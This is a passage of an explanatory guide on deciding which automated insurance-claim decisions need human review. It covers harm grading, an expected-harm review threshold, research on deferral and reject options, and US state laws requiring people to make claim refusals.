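The sum at stake is better evidence of severity if the insurer adjusts it for the customer's income. Economists base this adjustment on the falling marginal utility of income, which means that each extra pound adds less to a person's welfare than the one before.

The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, turns this idea into a weight. An analyst divides the median household income by the income of the household in question, after adjusting both for household size, and raises the result to a power:

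weight = (median income ÷ household income)^1.3

The power determines how quickly the weight rises as income falls. The 2022 edition used 1.3, and a firm should check the current edition when it sets its grades.

| Household income | Weight | A £200 loss counts as |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the median | 4.2 | £834 |
| Half the median | 2.5 | £492 |
| The median | 1 | £200 |
| Twice the median | 0.4 | £81 |

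If the boiler customer has half the median income and the jewellery household has twice the median, the boiler claim counts as £492 and the jewellery claim as about £3,650. The jewellery claim still counts about seven times as much as the boiler claim, down from 45 times before weighting. The two would count equally only if the jewellery household had almost 19 times the boiler customer's income.

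Income weighting cannot replace the other questions. It measures the loss of £200, but not what the customer may have to go without as a result, such as heating. The formula works best for small changes in income, and £9,000 is not a small change for most people. It also ignores savings, which is a serious gap for retired customers, because many have a low income but money in the bank.

The weight is more useful for setting the boundary between low and medium severity. If an insurer decides that a £400 loss is medium for a household on the median income, the equivalent loss is about £160 at half the median and £985 at twice the median. At the £160 boundary, the £200 boiler claim is medium on money alone. The insurer will seldom know a claimant's income, and asking everyone would be intrusive. It could use £160 only for products it sells mostly to people on low incomes, or use it for everybody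 and accept a few more medium grades.

### Four claims graded

The examples are the boiler and jewellery claims and two more invented cases. In one, a customer claims £600 for a stolen laptop, and the software proposes to refuse the claim as fraudulent after a fraud flag appears. In the other, a customer claims £40 for a broken lamp. The software proposes to refuse all four claims, and the grades assume that every refusal is wrong.

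| | Boiler, £200 | Jewellery, £9,000 | Suspected fraud, £600 | Lamp, £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Difficulty of undoing it | High | Low | High | Low |
| Duration | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Effect of delay | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Dependence | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Knock-on effects | High | Low | High | Low |
| Difficulty of contesting it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
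| **Harm grade** | **High** | **Medium** | **High** | **Low** |

Severity alone makes the boiler claim high harm, and the risk of illness would also have been enough by itself. The jewellery household suffers a substantial loss, but a later payment would make up for nearly all of it. The household also has a strong reason to complain about a missing £9,000.

In the fraud case, losing the £600 is the smaller harm. If the insurer records the customer as a fraudster and shares that record, other firms may refuse to deal with the customer long after the laptop dispute ends. The insurer may also decline to explain why it suspected fraud, which makes the decision hard to contest. If the software proposed only to hold the payment for two days and recorded nothing, the knock-on effects would be low and the grade would drop to medium or lower.

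The lamp claim is rated medium for how easily the customer can contest the decision, because few people would spend an evening arguing over £40. This does not change the claim's overall grade, since the customer can buy another lamp.

Different facts would change these grades without changing the sums. A 40-year-old with savings who makes the same £200 boiler claim in July would get a low grade. The jewellery claim would get a high grade if the owner had no savings and had been counting on the money for rent.

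Insurers will often lack some of these facts. The instructions for Canada's questionnaire tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, which gives unknown harm a low score. An insurer grading a refusal should instead assume at least a medium answer until it learns more. One question on the claim form, "Has this left anyone without heating, water or a safe place to sleep?", covers the most urgent facts in the boiler claim without asking about the customer's health.

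### Coarse grades and written reasons

A score can make a rough judgement about someone's hardship look like a measurement. In Canada's scheme, a system that scores 85 points out of 169 (50.3%, rounded to 50%) is Level II, and one that scores 86 (50.9%, rounded to 51%) is Level III. A single point can therefore determine whether a human has to make the final decision, even though nobody can judge the effects of a benefit system that finely.

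Using only three grades avoids most of this problem. The insurer only has to recognise that losing the heating in January is worse than losing jewellery, not decide whether the boiler claim deserves 71 or 74 points. It should also record a reason with each grade, such as "High: no heating in January, customer aged 82, no other heater." A colleague who learns that the customer does have another heater can then see that the reason is wrong and correct it, which would be impossible with only a score of 71.

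Some cases will still fall near a boundary, and the insurer can give those the higher grade. It can test the grades' reliability by having two employees grade the same 50 claims independently. Where they often disagree, the descriptions in the table need rewriting. A monetary threshold also involves judgement, since nobody can prove that £5,000 is the right limit rather than £4,500, but people rarely notice because the result is a round number.

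Deliberately grading harm too low is a bigger danger than grading it imprecisely. A manager who has to staff the reviews has a reason to grade harm as medium when it is high. Someone who is not responsible for the cost of the reviews should therefore write the insurer's grade descriptions.

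## How to turn a harm grade into a review threshold

Before the insurer can decide which cases need a person, it has to combine the harm grade with how likely the decision is to be wrong and whether a reviewer would notice the error. If software wrongly refused only one heating claim in 10,000, checking every refusal would take a great deal of staff time and help almost nobody.

### The rule in words and symbols

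Suppose that software proposes to refuse the £200 boiler claim. A review helps the customer only if the refusal is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. Multiplying the chances of these two things by the harm of a wrong refusal gives the harm that one review avoids on average. The insurer compares this with the cost of the reviewer's time and the harm of keeping the customer waiting. A person should review the case when

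p × r × H > c + d

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, r is the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, H is the harm if a wrong decision stands, c is the cost of the review, and d is the harm of waiting for the review.

Harm and review cost must be in the same unit, although harm to a customer is not money. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which covers decisions where some mistakes are worse than others, notes that a cost can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness. One workable unit is a point of harm, defined as the amount of harm the insurer would spend £1 to prevent. To find H for the boiler claim, a manager can ask how many £20 reviews the insurer would pay for to stop one household from wrongly losing its heating in January. If the answer is 100, H is 2,000 points. This is a judgement, but an insurer that refuses to state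 it still makes it when deciding how many reviewers to employ. Elkan also shows that multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the best decision unchanged, so only the ratio between harm and review cost matters.

If the software gets 5% of such claims wrong and reviewers correct 70% of its mistakes, a review prevents 0.05 × 0.7 × 2,000 = 70 points of harm and costs 20, so the insurer should review the claim.

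Dividing both sides of the rule by r × H gives the chance of error above which a review is worthwhile, so each harm grade has its own threshold. The table assumes that r is 0.7, c is 20 and waiting does no harm.

| Harm grade | H, in points | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 | 19% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| High | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| High, with a possible fraud record | 5,000 | 0.6% |

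If the software has a 5% chance of error on each claim, it can refuse the £40 lamp claim without human review, but a person has to review the boiler claim.

An insurer must not count the same harm in both H and d. Elkan illustrates this kind of mistake with German loan data, whose published costs are 0 for refusing a borrower who would default and 1 for refusing one who would repay. The bank has the same cash after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal. The person who set them had counted a missed profit as a loss. Elkan's correction concerns only the bank's cash, not what a creditworthy applicant loses when refused, but an insurer also needs a consistent baseline. It can measure all harm against the position the customer would be in if the insurer had made the right decision at once. Cold nights during the review then count toward d, and cold nights after a wrong refusal count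 toward H.

### Reviewers who spoil right decisions

A reviewer can also turn a right decision into a wrong one. If s is the chance of this happening and G is the harm it does, the full rule is

p × r × H − (1 − p) × s × G > c + d

For the boiler refusal, suppose reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of correct refusals and each mistake costs the insurer £200. This takes about 4 points off the 70, and the review is still well worth doing.

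When the software proposes to pay, H is close to zero because a wrong payment does the customer almost no harm. But a reviewer who refuses one valid claim in 100 causes 0.95 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 19 points of harm per review, and the customer also has to wait. Reviewing a proposed payment therefore mostly protects the insurer, unless the software may be paying too little.

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) used 15 public datasets, several of them about credit, fraud or medicine, to test the effect of reviewers' mistakes. Passing uncertain cases to a person saved money overall only when reviewers got fewer than 18% of them wrong. That limit depends on the researchers' cost assumptions, including that a missed case costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so an insurer would have to calculate its own.

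### From character recognition to unequal costs

The idea of letting a machine decline to decide comes from research on character recognition. Chow (1957) looked for the best possible recognition system by assigning weights to errors, correct answers and rejections, in which the machine gave no answer.

The resulting principle is called Chow's rule. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the machine should reject a case when the probability that its best answer is wrong is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. The insurer's rule becomes Chow's if reviewers correct every mistake, every mistake does one unit of harm, and waiting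 does no harm.

That version suits a machine reading characters if one misread character is about as bad as another. Later researchers let the costs differ. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case. Elkan considered errors with different costs and showed that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

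In his example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud exceeds 3.8%, but a $50 payment only once it exceeds 23%.

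This is a respectable argument for a monetary threshold, and it has become a standard example. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, includes a fraud example in which the cost also depends on the amount of each transaction. But Elkan's figures count the harm of a refusal to the customer as a flat $20, whoever the customer is. If the customer has no other card and the refusal does $500 of harm, the bank should approve the same $1,000 payment unless the chance of fraud exceeds 34%. The method can account for harm to customers if someone enters a realistic figure for it.

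### Ten thousand claims and 500 reviews

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims and can review 500 of them. Its reviewers correct 70% of the mistakes they see, and each review counts as a loss of 20 points. The claims fall into four groups that do not overlap. "Small essential" claims cover needs such as heating.

| Group | Claims | Chance of error (p) | Harm if wrong (H) | Harm avoided per review |
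|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 | 2% | 1,000 | 14 |
| Small essential | 400 | 5% | 2,000 | 70 |
| Fraud-flagged | 100 | 40% | 5,000 | 1,400 |
| Others | 9,000 | 3% | 150 | About 3 |

A monetary threshold would send the 500 large claims to reviewers. Reviewing them would prevent 500 × 14 = 7,000 points of harm at a cost of 10,000, so customer protection alone would not justify the reviews.

The harm rule selects the 100 flagged claims and the 400 small essential ones. For the same cost, reviewers avoid 140,000 points of harm on the flagged claims and 28,000 on the others. The total of 168,000 is 24 times what they avoid under the monetary threshold. Paying for a 501st review would not benefit customers, because it would have to go to a large claim and would cost 20 points to avoid 14.

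The harm rule misses most of the mistakes. The software gets about 340 claims wrong, and 270 of those are among the 9,000 that nobody reviews. Each of these mistakes is minor, but together they do about 40,000 points of harm. The affected customers depend on being able to ask for a review after the decision.

Chow's original rule, which uses only the chance of error, would choose the same 500 claims here, but only because the most harmful mistakes also happen to be the most likely. If the software got 6% of the other claims wrong instead of 3%, the rule would rank them ahead of the small essential claims. The insurer would then use 400 reviews to avoid about 2,500 points of harm when it could have avoided 28,000.

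### How far the result depends on the figures

Five-sixths of the benefit comes from 100 flagged claims, and most of that depends on the assumption that 40% of the proposed decisions on them are wrong. The accuracy of fraud flags varies widely between systems. If only 10% of those decisions were wrong, the harm rule would avoid 63,000 points in total. If there were no flagged claims and the spare 100 reviews went to large claims, it would avoid 29,400, still more than four times as much as the monetary threshold. Flagged claims rank above small essential ones as long as more than 2% of the decisions on the flagged claims are wrong.

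The order of the other groups is less certain. Large claims would rank above small essential ones if the harm of a wrong decision on a large claim exceeded 5,000 points, because 0.02 × 0.7 × 5,000 = 70. The harm could easily be that high when the claim is for a destroyed home. The insurer should group large claims that have a high harm grade with the other high-harm cases.

Waiting can reverse the result for the small essential claims. If the wait does 60 points of harm, each review does 80 points of harm in total and prevents 70, so reviewing these claims makes customers worse off on average. The insurer could drop these reviews or shorten the wait. If harm builds up at 30 points a day, a review is worthwhile only within about the first 40 hours, so a reviewer who takes three days to look at heating claims leaves these customers worse off. The wait does the most harm when the software was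 about to pay, because it then delays every valid claim in the queue.

The result also depends on r. If reviewers corrected only a fifth of the mistakes on small essential claims, each review would avoid 20 points of harm, just enough to break even. An insurer therefore needs evidence of how often its own reviewers correct mistakes before it relies on 0.7.

### Learning to defer

The example gives reviewers the same success rate on every claim, but an employee may be good at spotting a missing service record and poor at judging damage from a photograph. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued that automation partly involves choosing which cases to give to the software, and that choosing well depends on estimating both human and software error for each case. They found that even simple methods of choosing improved results in medical applications.

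Researchers call this approach learning to defer. A conventional reject option sends a person the cases in which the software has low confidence. A system that learns to defer also estimates whether a person would do better, so it can keep a difficult case that is even harder for people. Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and much of the later work assumed that all errors were equally serious and that reviewers always had time.

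Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) dropped both assumptions in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their system uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about each case. It then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, with a limit on how many each analyst can handle, because otherwise the best analyst could be assigned every case.

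"Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints" tests a method for deciding which cases go to human reviewers. On fraud alerts from synthetic bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The gain is modest, and results may differ with real analysts, who can get tired or start agreeing with the software.

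In the experiment's main setting, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost about one-eighteenth as much as accepting a fraudulent one. Alves and colleagues tried other ratios, but even in the setting most favourable to applicants, a wrongful rejection cost less than a third as much. The system minimises whatever costs the bank gives it, so a bank could adopt the method and still leave honest customers poorly protected.

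Reviewers can also differ in cost and accuracy. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses this case and the tendency of earlier methods to overuse expensive generalists. Its practical test involved choosing between language models, but the same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose a specialist corrects 90% of mistakes and costs 60 points, while an ordinary handler corrects 70% and costs 20. On a flagged claim, the specialist prevents another 0.4 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 400 points of harm for 40 points of extra cost. On a small essential claim, the specialist prevents only another 20 points of harm, so the ordinary handler should take it.

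These methods need a lot of data about people. To learn which handler is best at which claims, an insurer may have to pay several of them to decide the same claim, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) looks for ways to limit that expense. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers another difficulty, that the system receives human feedback late and only on the cases it passes to a person. An insurer that never reviews lamp claims will not find out if its software starts getting them wrong. Most insurers would do better to start with a table of groups and rough error rates, like the one above, and also review a random sample of the claims that would otherwise go unreviewed.

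### Thresholds that move with the queue

The example sets the burden of a review at 20 points, however busy the reviewers are. In practice, each extra case delays those behind it, and the delay grows quickly as a team approaches its limit. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the standard queueing model to human checks on AI output. In that model, the average wait is proportional to u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy.

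Bartolucci and Vivo's rule for reviewers closely resembles the insurer's. A reviewer should check a piece of work when the chance of error exceeds the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of the harm of an error and the effectiveness of review. When the queue lengthens, that cost rises, and so does the threshold. In one illustration, risky cases become more common, the queue fills up, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then skip more of the doubtful cases just when there are more of them, which Bartolucci and Vivo call "troubling".

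*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) derives the same behaviour and recommends it. In its model, the best policy raises the threshold as the backlog grows, so that reviewers still reach the riskiest cases promptly. It usually lowers the threshold when the software becomes less reliable. In a simulation of content moderation, a fixed threshold led to a severe error rate of 41%. Adjusting the threshold to the queue reduced the rate to 4.7%, and adjusting it to the software's reliability as well reduced the rate to 2.5%.

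These figures are weak evidence about insurance. The simulated reviewers never make mistakes, and the paper gives the capacity of five reviewers who each handle 1.2 tasks a minute as 7.5 tasks instead of 6. The fixed threshold also left the queue almost empty, so it seems to have failed mainly by sending reviewers too few cases.

Whether a moving threshold is acceptable depends on what happens to the cases below it. If the software refuses them, customers lose out because the insurer is short of staff. A cold spell, for example, would bring in more boiler claims and lengthen the queue, and an insurer that raised its threshold would stop reviewing some of them just when heating mattered most. It should at least raise H at the same time. If H doubles when the cost of reviewer time doubles, the threshold stays the same. The insurer could also bear the cost itself by paying the small claims it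 has no time to review.

### Why some triggers should ignore the score

A trigger based on p × r × H is a scored trigger, which fires when a calculated value passes a cut-off. It works only if p, the chance of error, is roughly right. If the software estimates p at 0.5% for a small essential claim when it is really 5%, the calculated benefit of a review is 7 points instead of 70, and no one reviews the claim.

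Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2000, when *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections if the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case.

Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction and found that it can do poorly on rare cases. In this method, the software gives a set of possible answers, large enough to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. If the set does not contain exactly one answer, the case goes to a person. In the tests, the standard version included the right answer for only 30.5% of the rare cases that had serious consequences if missed, because the 90% is an average over all cases and most of them are common ones. An insurer whose software is "90% reliable" should therefore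 check how reliable it is on unusual claims.

Setting a separate standard for each class raised the figure to 92.2%, but the software then sent 38% of all cases to human reviewers. The most cautious version sent them 72%, while the hypothetical insurer can review only 5%.

Software can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways to choose which of a language model's answers to financial questions a person should check. For two of the three models tested, ranking the answers by a signal from inside the model caught more errors than ranking them by the model's own estimate of whether it was right. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, the difference was 7.5 percentage points for one model and 12 for the other. These were small models, and a claims system may behave differently, but a firm should not assume that software will report low confidence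 in its worst mistakes.

The software's confidence is least informative when a case is unlike anything in its training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes this "novelty" from ambiguity, where the software has seen similar cases but either decision could be right. A claim from a customer whose boiler failed while they were in hospital may be novel to software trained on ordinary claims.

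A hard trigger avoids these problems because it fires whenever a stated fact is present, whatever the software's confidence. For example, it could fire whenever the software proposes to refuse a claim for heating, which the insurer can check without estimating p. Hard triggers make most sense where H is high and the insurer has little reason to trust p. With fraud flags, H is high and the estimate of p may come from the same system that raised the suspicion. Scored triggers are better for ordinary claims, where a mistake does less damage and there are enough past decisions to check the estimates.

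But hard triggers create work that the insurer cannot put off. Wang and Rachev show that if this compulsory work exceeds the reviewers' capacity, adjusting the thresholds will not help. Either the queue grows without limit or the firm breaks its own rule. In the example, the flagged and small essential claims fill all 500 reviews, which leaves no room for a busy week. With enough staff for 600 reviews, the team would be 83% busy, and with enough for 525 it would be 95% busy. An insurer that adds a hard trigger should first count how many cases the trigger would have caught in the past year, including in the worst week.

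### Ranking cases when reviewers are scarce

After sending every case that meets a hard trigger to a reviewer, the insurer can rank the remaining cases by p × r × H, minus any harm from waiting, and work down the list until it runs out of reviewers or the next review is no longer worth its cost. If some reviews take much longer than others, it should divide each case's score by its review time. Reviewing a flagged claim for three hours avoids 1,400 points of harm, or about 8 a minute. Reviewing a small essential claim for 15 minutes avoids 70 points, or about 5 a minute. The flagged claim still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin than if the insurer compared the totals.

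If the invented insurer could do only 300 reviews, it would review the 100 flagged claims and half of the small essential ones. This would avoid 154,000 points of harm, so cutting reviews by 40% would lose only 8% of the benefit. However, the software would get about ten of the 200 unreviewed claims wrong, including seven that reviewers would have corrected for customers. If the insurer had made both groups hard triggers, it would have to hire more reviewers or openly narrow a trigger.

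Ranking claims needs less accurate probabilities than a fixed threshold does, at least among claims with the same harm grade. Elkan describes a common type of software whose probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 100%, although it tends to put cases in the right order. The right order is enough to choose between two boiler claims, but choosing between a boiler claim and a laptop claim takes more accurate probabilities, because the insurer multiplies each one by a different H. The insurer can check the probabilities against reviewed cases. About 5% of the claims to which the software gave a 5% chance of error should turn out to have been wrongly decided.

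An insurer that cannot agree on values for H can instead divide a fixed number of reviews between groups of claims. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) similarly limits the share of cases that the software may decline to decide, instead of relying on error costs. The insurer could reserve 100 reviews for flagged claims, 300 for essential ones and 100 for everything else, then rank the claims in each group by chance of error. This still involves a judgement about harm, but managers may find it easier to discuss numbers of reviews than the value of a week without heating.

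The insurer should use p × r × H to choose which cases to review, then order them by how quickly delay causes harm. The two rankings can differ. Reviewing a flagged laptop claim may prevent far more harm than reviewing a boiler claim, even if leaving the laptop claim until tomorrow would do little harm.

### A separate monetary threshold for payments

The same formula gives a monetary threshold if the insurer replaces the customer's harm with its own loss. If 2% of proposed payments are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of the errors and a review costs £20, it is worth checking payments above 20 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about £1,400. With the same catch rate and review cost, a £5,000 threshold makes sense only if the software gets about 0.6% of payments wrong.

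The calculation should also include the harm that waiting does to the customer. If a delayed payment does 60 points of harm, the threshold rises from about £1,400 to £5,700. An insurer that counts only its own costs will therefore set the threshold too low and delay payments it should have let through.

In the 10,000-claim example, reviewing the large claims did little for customers, but it may be well worth the insurer's money. If the software proposed to pay a £9,000 jewellery claim and had a 2% chance of being wrong, a review would save the insurer £126 on average. The insurer should keep the monetary threshold for such payments and give those reviews a separate budget, so that expensive jewellery claims don't use up the time set aside for people without heating. A person should review a case if it meets either threshold, and the record should show which one it met, because a reviewer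 looking for an overpayment will read the file differently from one looking for a wrongful refusal.

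## Sending every refusal to a human

The simplest hard trigger sends a claim to a person whenever the software proposes to refuse it, and only that person may refuse the claim. The software may still pay claims by itself. An insurer can apply this rule by looking only at the software's proposed decision, without estimating the customer's hardship or the software's chance of error.

### Why the rule covers refusals and not payments

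The rule exists because wrong refusals do more harm than wrong payments. On the earlier figures, reviewing the £200 boiler refusal prevents 70 points of harm and causes 20, while reviewing a proposed payment would mostly delay the customer's money.

The rule keeps payments fast because only refusals wait for review. Suppose software handles 10,000 claims and proposes to pay 8,000 and refuse 2,000. The insurer pays the 8,000 at once and has a person review the other 2,000. If it reviewed 2,000 claims picked at random instead, it would delay about 1,600 payments and send about 1,600 refusals without review.

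Sending every refusal to a human is a cruder rule than a threshold based on expected harm. Reviewing the £40 lamp refusal is worth the cost only if more than 19% of such refusals are wrong, but the rule requires a review regardless. The rule also suits lending less well than claims, because a wrongly approved loan can leave someone with a debt they cannot repay, and the rule does not send approvals to a human.

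### Insurers that follow the rule by choice

Lemonade promised in 2021 never to let AI reject a claim automatically, but it still automates payments. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026), an essay on American insurance law, cites the company's report that software alone handled roughly 55% of its claims approvals by the end of 2025.

Other home and motor insurers generally say that AI only assists trained adjusters when a claim might end in a refusal, an underpayment or a fraud investigation, according to Schwarcz. He adds that they disclose little about how they use the tools, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the adjuster really decides. An insurer could also keep a promise never to reject claims automatically and still let its software reduce or delay them.

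### Health insurance laws in California and Arizona

American health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment because they do not consider it medically necessary. They may decide this before the treatment, in a process called prior authorisation, or afterwards. Several states now require a human to make or review these refusals.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) covers decisions on medical necessity before, during and after treatment. Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. The reviewer must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. When the insurer writes to a doctor to refuse treatment, it must give the name and direct telephone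 number of the professional responsible.

*Insurers Face New Rules as AI Enters the Claims Process* (Leong and Kumarasamy, 2025) describes the law, in effect since January 2025, as a ban on refusals based solely on an algorithm. The ban is stricter, because it does not include the word "solely". Another sentence in the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for licensed professionals, which, read literally, would include approvals. But the ban mentions only denial, delay and modification, so software can probably still approve treatment.

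Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial of a claim or of prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law does not list the records the director must read.

Arizona's final law does not mention AI. An earlier version of the bill barred AI by name and made a denial without individual review an act of unprofessional conduct. It also covered refusals based on experimental treatment or any other reason that involved medical judgement. The final law covers fewer grounds for refusal, but it applies whether the recommendation came from a machine or a nurse. Unlike California's law, it does not cover delay or part-payment.

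### The laws that followed

Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) lists Maryland, Nebraska and Texas alongside Arizona as states that passed laws in 2025 on AI in health insurance decisions. Schwarcz counts the Nebraska and Texas laws among those that require physicians to make certain decisions.

RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) summarise laws from seven more states. The table follows these summaries and adds Indiana's law, which Mondaq and RISE describe. The entry for Alabama's reviewer comes from *Alabama bill would restrict insurers’ use of AI in prior authorization decisions* in Becker's Hospital Review, which describes the version of the bill that the state Senate passed. Downcoding means paying for a cheaper service than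 the one the provider billed for.

| State | Decisions covered | Who must decide or review | Basis for the decision | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Denials on medical necessity | Licensed physician or health professional | Individual patient data | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa | Denying, delaying or downgrading a prior authorisation request | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Criteria that the insurer must name in writing | 1 July 2026 |
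| Indiana | Downcoding on medical necessity | Human employee or contractor | The patient's medical record | 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama | Denials of prior authorisation | Physician or other qualified provider | Medical history and individual circumstances | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado | Denials on medical necessity | Qualified professional | Individual clinical history | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | Adverse coverage decisions | Licensed health care provider | Clinical judgement, which AI output may not override | 1 January 2027 |
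| Utah | Adverse coverage decisions | Human reviewer | Independent medical judgement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Downcoding | A person | Current medical coding guidelines | 1 January 2028 |

Several of these laws forbid insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for a refusal. That wording is weaker than California's, because an insurer could argue that any human involvement satisfies it. Schwarcz makes this point about a similar federal standard, which he thinks even Cigna's very short reviews might technically meet. According to WSB-TV's *Lawmakers want to limit how health insurance companies use AI*, Representative Todd Jones worried during the Georgia legislature's debate on its bill that a clinician could look at a case "for a microsecond" and sign.

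Schwarcz writes that no state law on physician review specifies how long a reviewer must spend, what materials to examine or whether the reviewer may disagree. He overstates the point about materials, because California lists what a reviewer must consider, though a list cannot ensure that the reviewer reads the file. The laws also don't cover much of the health insurance market, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating employers' health plans.

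### Florida's attempt to cover home and motor claims

In July 2026, Schwarcz described these reforms as largely confined to health insurance. Colorado extended one of its regulations to motor insurers in October 2025, but he cites that regulation for its duty to audit software for bias and error, which is different from sending refusals to a person.

Florida came close to going further with the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), which would have required a "qualified human professional" to make every decision to deny a claim, deny part of it or reduce a payment. The professional had to have authority under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny that claim. The Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), lists a few exceptions, such as reinsurance and title insurance, but not home or motor insurance.

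If AI had helped with the claim, the professional would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently, check the accuracy of the AI's output, and conclude that the claim was not payable or that the payment should be lower. The insurer would have had to record who decided, when and why.

An earlier version imposed the same duties when an ordinary rule-based algorithm had helped with the claim. The final version dropped the word "algorithm", so an insurer with simpler software might have avoided the independent analysis, though a person would still have had to make the refusal.

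The House passed the bill 108 to 0 on 5 March 2026, but it died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's official record, *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). The idea may return. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reported in November that the new House speaker, Sam Garrison, had urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent.

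Other states could also copy a model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL). The June 2025 draft, which would bind insurers only in states that enact it, requires a qualified human to make any decision to deny all or part of a claim (NCOIL, 2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* traces the model to legislation that failed in Florida.

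### The lawsuit over nH Predict

According to Schwarcz, UnitedHealthcare and Humana use a tool called nH Predict to help assess whether patients need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. The tool predicts the length of stay from details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and ability to function.

In November 2023, a class action against UnitedHealth began in a federal court in Minnesota. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer treated the predicted number of days as a limit and stopped paying once they had passed, without enough regard to the patient's recovery. They also allege that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the prediction, and that about 90% of the resulting refusals were reversed on appeal.

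The court has not established that any of this is true. Leong and Kumarasamy report that in February 2025 it allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, but such a ruling does not decide the facts. Schwarcz still described the claims as allegations in July 2026.

The 90% figure describes only the refusals that patients appealed, and Leong and Kumarasamy note that few patients did. People often misread it. Leong and Kumarasamy write that the tool "reportedly had error rates as high as 90%", and in WLRN's interview *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, the technology expert Jude Odu takes the reversals as proof that the AI performs badly.

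Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 patients, ten appeal and nine win. The reversal rate is 90%. If all the patients who did not appeal were rightly refused, the insurer made nine mistakes, an error rate of 0.9%. If they were all wrongly refused, it made 999 mistakes, an error rate of 99.9%. In general,

error rate = a × w + (1 − a) × u

where a is the share of patients who appeal, w is the share of appeals that reveal a mistake, and u is the share of mistakes among everyone else. The appeals tell the insurer nothing certain about u. If u were 10%, the overall error rate would be 10.8%.

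Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make u lower than w. But some patients with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal. A reversal also does not always mean the original decision was wrong, because the patient may have supplied new evidence. To estimate the error rate, the insurer would need to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

The low number of appeals is still a good reason to review refusals before they go out. A bill before the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) recorded a concern that safeguards should apply at the first denial, not only on appeal. In the example, the appeals process helped at most nine patients, no matter how many of the other 990 deserved care.

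### What counts as a refusal

If only a person may refuse a claim, an insurer can save on reviewers by having software approve £1 of a £200 claim, or keep asking for documents until the customer gives up. The insurer should therefore apply the rule to every adverse decision, including part-payments and long delays.

| What the software proposes or does | When a person should take over |
|---|---|
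| Pay part of the claim | Before the payment, if it is lower for any reason except a fixed deduction in the policy |
| Ask for more documents | Before a second request |
| Leave the claim waiting | After a time limit, such as one day for heating or two weeks for jewellery |
| Close the claim because the customer has not replied | Before closing it |
| Cancel the policy | Before the cancellation takes effect |

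The limits in the table are suggestions, but several American laws deal with the same problem. The downcoding laws in Illinois and Indiana concern part-payment, as did the words "reduce a claim payment" in Florida's bill. California's ban on modifying care covers an insurer that approves ten days of treatment when the doctor asked for twenty.

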